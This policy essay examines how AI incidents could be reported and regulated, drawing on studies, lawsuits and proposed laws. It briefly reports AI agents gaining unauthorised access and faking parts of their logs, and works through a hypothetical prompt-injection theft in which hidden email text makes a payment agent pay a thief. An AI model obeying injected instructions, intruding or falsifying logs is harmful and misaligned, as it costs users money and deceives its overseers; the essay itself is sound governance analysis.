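If OpenAI's system detects 90 per cent of users who show suicidal intent and never flags anyone by mistake, a measured share of 0.15 per cent means that about 1.3 million people showed such intent. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, the true number is about 445,000. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to choose between such figures. Expert review is also uncertain. In a related exercise, clinicians who judged whether the chatbot's answers to distressed users were acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

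Individual records can reveal more. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the allegation is accurate, the public learned about these flags only because his family sued.

Developers also publish accounts of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. OpenAI issues similar reports on scams, propaganda and hacking. These reports describe how attacks worked, which helps other companies recognise similar ones. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and doesn't say how many it left out or failed to detect.

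The older duty to report child sexual abuse material produces at least one regular count of reports. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, nearly 80 times as many. The company attributed the rise to more users, new ways to upload images and more staff to review reports. All three could raise the count without any change in how often a typical user broke the law.

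Warnings about the most serious dangers can be harder to check. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned publicly in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons, based on internal studies the company had not released. There are good reasons not to publish details that could help a bioterrorist, but a regulator with access to the studies would not have to rely on the company's word.

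### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed whether to alert the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. It approached the Canadian police after the shooting.

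No one can know whether a warning eight months earlier would have prevented the attack. The choice was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because many people write violent fiction or say things they do not mean. If police received every flagged conversation, they would have too many reports and too little information to tell them apart, as CyberTipline investigators already do. OpenAI still said later that it would refer more cases to the police, so it evidently thought its old threshold had been too high.

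The case also shows a gap in the new laws. A shooting by a human user that kills or seriously injures fewer than 50 people does not fit any of SB 53's four types of incident. The European definition includes incidents in which AI indirectly leads to a death, but somebody would first have to show that the chatbot had contributed. Under both laws, the duty to report begins with an incident, but OpenAI's decision in June 2025 concerned a person who had not yet hurt anyone. Only the company knew how many similar accounts it had closed.

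### The five tests in late 2026

| Test | Reports to California | Press-based databases | Developers' own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known kinds of event | No: mostly catastrophes | Partly: whatever makes the news | Partly: events on their own systems, but rarely what happens to users afterwards |
| Classifies consistently | Partly: one legal definition, hard to apply | Partly: each database has its own categories | No: each company sets its own |
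| Can be set against exposure | No | No | Yes, inside the company |
| Gaps can be estimated | No | Hardly | Perhaps, with outside access |
| Open to the regulator in time | Yes, if the company reports | Yes, once the story is public | Rarely |

The developers' records would be the most useful to a regulator, much as Uber's were, but they have a large gap. Some companies release a model's weights for anyone to download, so people can run the model on their own computers, where its developer sees none of their conversations. A reporting system built on developers' logs could make such models look safe because nobody was monitoring their use.

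The number of unreported incidents is harder to estimate for AI than for car crashes. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on the press, so they are not independent, and comparing them would not reliably show how many incidents both miss. A regulator that collected reports from victims such as Hugging Face could check how many of the reported incidents also appeared in developers' logs. No one has published such a comparison.

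California's first yearly report may not help much. Cal OES only has to include critical safety incidents that it has reviewed, and it has already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. The report could therefore leave out the incident that the state is suing OpenAI over.

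## How should AI incident reporting work without pre-approval?

A regulator can demand incident reports from a company it has never licensed, as NHTSA does with carmakers, but it still has to decide what to ask for, whom to ask and what to do with the reports. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and divided the design of an incident reporting system into seven dimensions.

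| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible for it |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders may report to a company, a regulator or another public body |
| Type of incident | Safety (the AI harms people), security (someone attacks the AI) or rights (for example, discrimination) |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm |
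| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with other bodies, publication, audit or regulatory action |

The goal of an incident reporting system, whether learning or enforcement, limits the other design choices. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they can be fined for it. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggested that AI may need a separate system for each. They did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, so the case for any particular design rests mainly on what happened in other industries.

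### Who must report

The regulator first needs a register of the companies that have to report. NHTSA's crash order names the companies it covers, so the agency can at least see which ones have not reported and ask them why. Registration need not delay a launch, because a company can submit its contact details and a list of its models online and start operating the same day.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would have the Secretary of Commerce draw up such a list. The Secretary would set capability or other thresholds and designate the developers whose models cross them. The bill also covers anyone who modifies a model enough to take it over a threshold, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

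Gailmard and colleagues suggest scaling the reporting duty to a firm's size, technical skill and access to the model's output. A five-person company building a scheduling tool on someone else's model can't staff a reporting office, but it could file a short form after a death, a serious injury or a large loss, and leave the technical details to the model's developer. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a tiny company can run an agent with access to thousands of bank accounts.

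Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because no company operates them centrally. The reporting duty can still apply to businesses that run such a model for customers, but it won't cover someone who runs one at home, and a criminal will not file a report. For those cases the regulator has to rely on reports from victims, banks and security researchers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every report give the exact model and version. This would let the regulator group incidents even when no developer has the logs, though many incidents would still be missing from the data.

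### What should trigger a report

Gailmard and colleagues would first require reports of a few severe events and widen the list later, as the FDA did with Sentinel, a drug-monitoring programme. But severe events are too rare for regulators to learn much from them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Drone operators with exemptions had to report malfunctions even when nobody was hurt, and the FAA stopped receiving that information when it narrowed the reporting requirement.

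The House bill has a useful test for near misses. A developer would have to report a case in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. This leaves out the enormous number of dangerous requests that safeguards block as intended. The bill also covers attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, whether or not anyone is injured. It would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it exempts only behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

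Critics of CIRCIA, the US cyber-incident law, fear that trivial reports will swamp the agency, and the same could happen with AI. The regulator could ask for full reports of severe events and serious near misses, and only quarterly totals for the rest. *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, from Bloomberg Government, describes a similar proposal, except that reports of near misses would be voluntary. The totals should be public, because surgeons could not see the thousands of stapler malfunctions in the FDA's summary reports.

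Vague wording or generous exemptions can make any reporting trigger ineffective. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

### Categories and exposure

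Lyft appeared to have thirty times Uber's rate of assaults and harassment largely because the two companies counted different things. AI incident reporting has the same problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. They argue that legal definitions need to agree, because these determine who must report, but that several taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions. For example, a reporting form can have separate fields for what harm occurred and what caused it.

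Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the agent's situation, such as a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term "cognitive error" describes the agent's visible behaviour without implying that it thinks like a person.

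Any fixed list of incident categories will become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other". Categories based on the harm and the function that failed should last longer. The regulator can add new codes without changing the old ones, so that it can still compare incidents from different years.

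AI incident reporting rules also have to specify whether a fault that affects 10,000 users counts as one incident or 10,000. Europe's DORA rules for financial firms combine related incidents that share a root cause (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). An AI incident form could give the fault one incident number and record how many people it affected.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crashes can be turned into a meaningful rate. Without usage figures from AI companies, researchers have to estimate usage themselves. For example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support about it.

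| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The database entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate of harmful responses fell by nearly half. But the estimates combine OpenAI's published percentages with web-traffic data and assume that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. Mengesha and colleagues' model gave only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. Requiring each company to report its own figures would remove most of this guesswork.

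Companies may object that their usage figures are trade secrets, as ride-hailing companies did in California, but here too rounded monthly totals for each product and broad type of use would be enough. For agents, the totals should count tasks rather than users, because one user may assign a thousand times as many tasks as another.

### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can reconstruct an agent's mistake only if someone has kept the logs. Anthropic found its three unauthorised intrusions by searching old test records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a log should contain after a security incident, including the agent's messages, reasoning text, memory changes and tool use, and who gave it the task.

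The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not require those fields. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to recognise an attack planted in small steps. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The researchers recommend longer periods for riskier work, such as handling money.

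Longer retention also exposes more private conversations to hackers and courts, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data without names. It makes sense for a company to keep ordinary chats briefly and to keep detailed logs for agents that can spend money or change computer systems. The company can hold the full log for investigators and send the regulator a redacted extract. It should also store the log where the agent can't edit it, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

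### More than one way to report

Developers cannot see every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Aviation shows the value of collecting reports from several sources. The full version of Wei and Heim's paper describes an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports and add information to another 7 per cent.

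*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports under common standards. Deployers know how they configured a model, users know what happened to them, and employees may know what their company left out of its report.

Outside researchers often find a flaw before it hurts anyone, but may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had seven fields, and another organisation's had 53. A researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms.

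Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send a report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It asks a few questions first and then shows only the relevant fields, a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to decide which reports were urgent. CERT/CC was among the organisations the team consulted.

More reporting channels produce more duplicates, as John Howard found in CERT/CC's files. A shared incident number would make duplicates easier to merge. But some overlap is useful for estimating how many incidents are missing.

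### Safe harbour

Pilots report their errors to NASA partly because the FAA limits the penalties for those who do. Similarly, in a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But protection does not guarantee participation. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar system that NASA runs for them. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little technical data, could be just as reluctant.

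The House bill would require developers to file reports and would strictly limit how those reports could be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent or respond to a threat to public safety or national security, or to enforce the reporting requirement.

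Victims might reasonably object that a safe harbour protects the company that harmed them. The bill would let them sue using evidence obtained independently, and it protects only material created solely for the report, so ordinary logs should remain available to a court. But victims can't ask for logs if they don't know an incident happened, so companies protected by a safe harbour should have to tell the people affected, as California requires after a data breach.

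The limit on regulation goes too far, because if fifty reports described the same failing safeguard, a developer could challenge a new rule by arguing that the regulator had learned of the problem from those reports. It would be better to protect reports of near misses more strongly than reports of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses voluntarily.

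### An end date for secrecy

Uber's 2014 file on problem drivers became public more than eleven years after the company prepared it. The House bill exempts AI reports from public-records laws with no end date, so the same could happen again. A better rule would require publishing the number and type of incidents each quarter, and the descriptions once the developer had fixed the fault or after a fixed period, such as a year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades national rules partly on whether officials have published records of how they handled specific AI incidents.

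Publishing incident reports can expose victims or help attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest avoiding free text in public reports and using categories broad enough that each contains many cases. They also warn that someone could attack a company to force confidential information into its incident report. These risks justify withholding names, private messages and details of unfixed weaknesses, but they don't justify withholding incident counts.

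### Audit, penalties and staff

Cruise's reports didn't mention that its car had dragged a woman, so a regulator needs a way to check what companies send. An auditor could draw a random sample of an agent's tasks from the logs, look for incidents and see how many the company had reported. That would measure underreporting directly, which almost none of the reporting systems in other industries could do.

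The House bill lets the Secretary inspect records and issue subpoenas. The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Compulsory reporting may also deter carelessness. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general.

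Harsh penalties can backfire because firms that fear lawsuits may write less down. The law should therefore penalise missing logs and concealed incidents more heavily than honest but late reports.

Regulators also need staff to read the reports. California's utilities commission had one employee to review years' worth of ride-hailing data. The House bill provides no money for analysis. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a $10 million budget in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. They recommend working with universities, and cite a project in which academics found harmful reactions to cancer drugs that clinical trials and routine reports had missed.

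Legislators may not want to pay for another agency. They could charge large developers a fee based on use, although the agency would then depend on the industry's money. If the agency is to receive confidential reports, it should be separate from the regulator, like NASA's aviation reporting programme. The regulator would still receive compulsory reports.

### One theft from start to finish

Suppose a company called Pellam sells an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. The agent runs on another developer's model. On 1 June, the agent opens an email that seems to come from a bakery's flour supplier. Hidden text in the email says the supplier has changed banks, and the agent pays $18,400 to a thief.

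*Detection.* Pellam's automatic monitor does not flag the payment because the amount is normal for the bakery. The real supplier asks for its money on 4 June, and the baker complains through the app. Pellam keeps its logs for 180 days, so it can search them for the same trick. It finds 40 emails with similar hidden text from the past 90 days. A filter blocked 25 of them, and nine payments failed only because the customer's account held too little money. Six payments went through, for a total of $71,000.

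*Classification.* Pellam records one security incident with six thefts and nine near misses. The 25 blocked emails go into its quarterly total. It lists three causes, following Ezell and colleagues:

- System factor: the software asked for human approval only above $20,000.
- Contextual factor: a thief had planted instructions in an email.
- Cognitive error: the agent failed to understand that the text did not come from someone it should obey.

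In this example, the law requires a report within seven days of discovering losses above $50,000 from a single cause. The six payments together exceed that amount, though none does alone. Pellam files a report on 9 June with the model version, the tools involved and redacted logs, and notifies all six customers. A second report in July describes the fix.

*Exposure.* Pellam runs the same search on the previous 90 days, when it had far fewer customers.

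| | Earlier 90 days | Latest 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent handled | 250,000 | 1.2 million |
| Thefts found in the logs | 2 | 6 |
| Thefts per million payments | 8 | 5 |

Thefts tripled, but the rate per payment fell by more than a third. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the risk per payment had stayed the same, at least two of the eight thefts would fall in the earlier period by chance about 41 per cent of the time. With only 30 days of logs, Pellam could not have made the comparison.

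Banks separately report four thefts from Pellam's customers in the latest period, three of which are among the six on Pellam's list. Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of about eight thefts (6 × 4 ÷ 3), one more than the seven on the two lists combined. The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough.

An entry published in the public register in July names Pellam and the model, and gives the type of attack, the losses, the number of payments and the estimated total. It omits the customers' names and, for 90 days, the exact wording of the hidden text. A second company that uses the same model reads the entry, searches its own logs and finds two more thefts.

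### When the first incident is a catastrophe

Pellam and its regulator could learn from these thefts because each was small and there were several, which would not be true of an accident that kills millions of people the first time it happens.

A clean record says surprisingly little about such an accident. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

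(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which was also used to calculate the limits for drug trials and driverless miles. After 30,000 tests without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 per use. At that rate, ten million public uses of the model would lead to about 1,000 disasters. Even after thirty years without an AI catastrophe, the risk could still be nearly 10 per cent a year. The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but AI models keep changing.

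Because the same arithmetic applies to tests before release, the case for prior approval rests on testing what a model can do, not on running it many times and seeing no disaster. Examiners can check, without harming anyone, whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and whether skilled attackers can get past its safeguards. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to prepare a "national security case" before deployment and to notify the government of incidents afterwards.

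Gailmard and colleagues recount how more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing. The US Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. Congress could learn from those deaths and protect later patients, but a large enough catastrophe might leave no such opportunity.

In simplified form, prior testing is worthwhile if:

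q × r × L > C

Testing is worth its cost if qrL > C, where q is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe without testing, r is the share of that risk testing would remove, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the cost of testing, including benefits that people miss during the delay. If testing costs $5 billion and removes 20 per cent of the risk, it is worth its cost when q is above 2.5 per cent for a $1 trillion loss, or above 0.25 per cent for a $10 trillion loss.

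Defenders of permissionless innovation can dispute every term. They can say C is larger than it looks because, as Wildavsky argued, existing hazards keep doing damage while people wait. People could die because a model that improves diagnosis was delayed by a year. The share r may be small because, as Gailmard and colleagues accept, general-purpose models behave unpredictably in real use and later modifications can weaken their safety features. Nobody can measure q, so an approval agency might block useful products on speculation. Approval can also protect large companies from new competitors.

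They can add that catastrophes often have smaller precursors, which a good reporting system would catch. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, injured nobody but prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases. This argument is strong for dangers that grow gradually, but much weaker for an engineered pathogen, whose first release might also be the first sign that a model had helped make it.

Thierer would let an invention go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. For a catastrophe that has never happened, much of the evidence would have to come from tests, so even his approach needs somebody to run them and disclose the results. The House bill would require some of this disclosure. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but they would have to report within seven days if they learned that it could materially help someone make a biological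 weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

But the bill does not require companies to test for those abilities. A company that never tested for them would have nothing to report, much like an online service that doesn't scan for child abuse images. Congress could require companies to test for a short list of catastrophic abilities before release and send the results to the government. The remaining disagreement would be over whether the government could stop the release.
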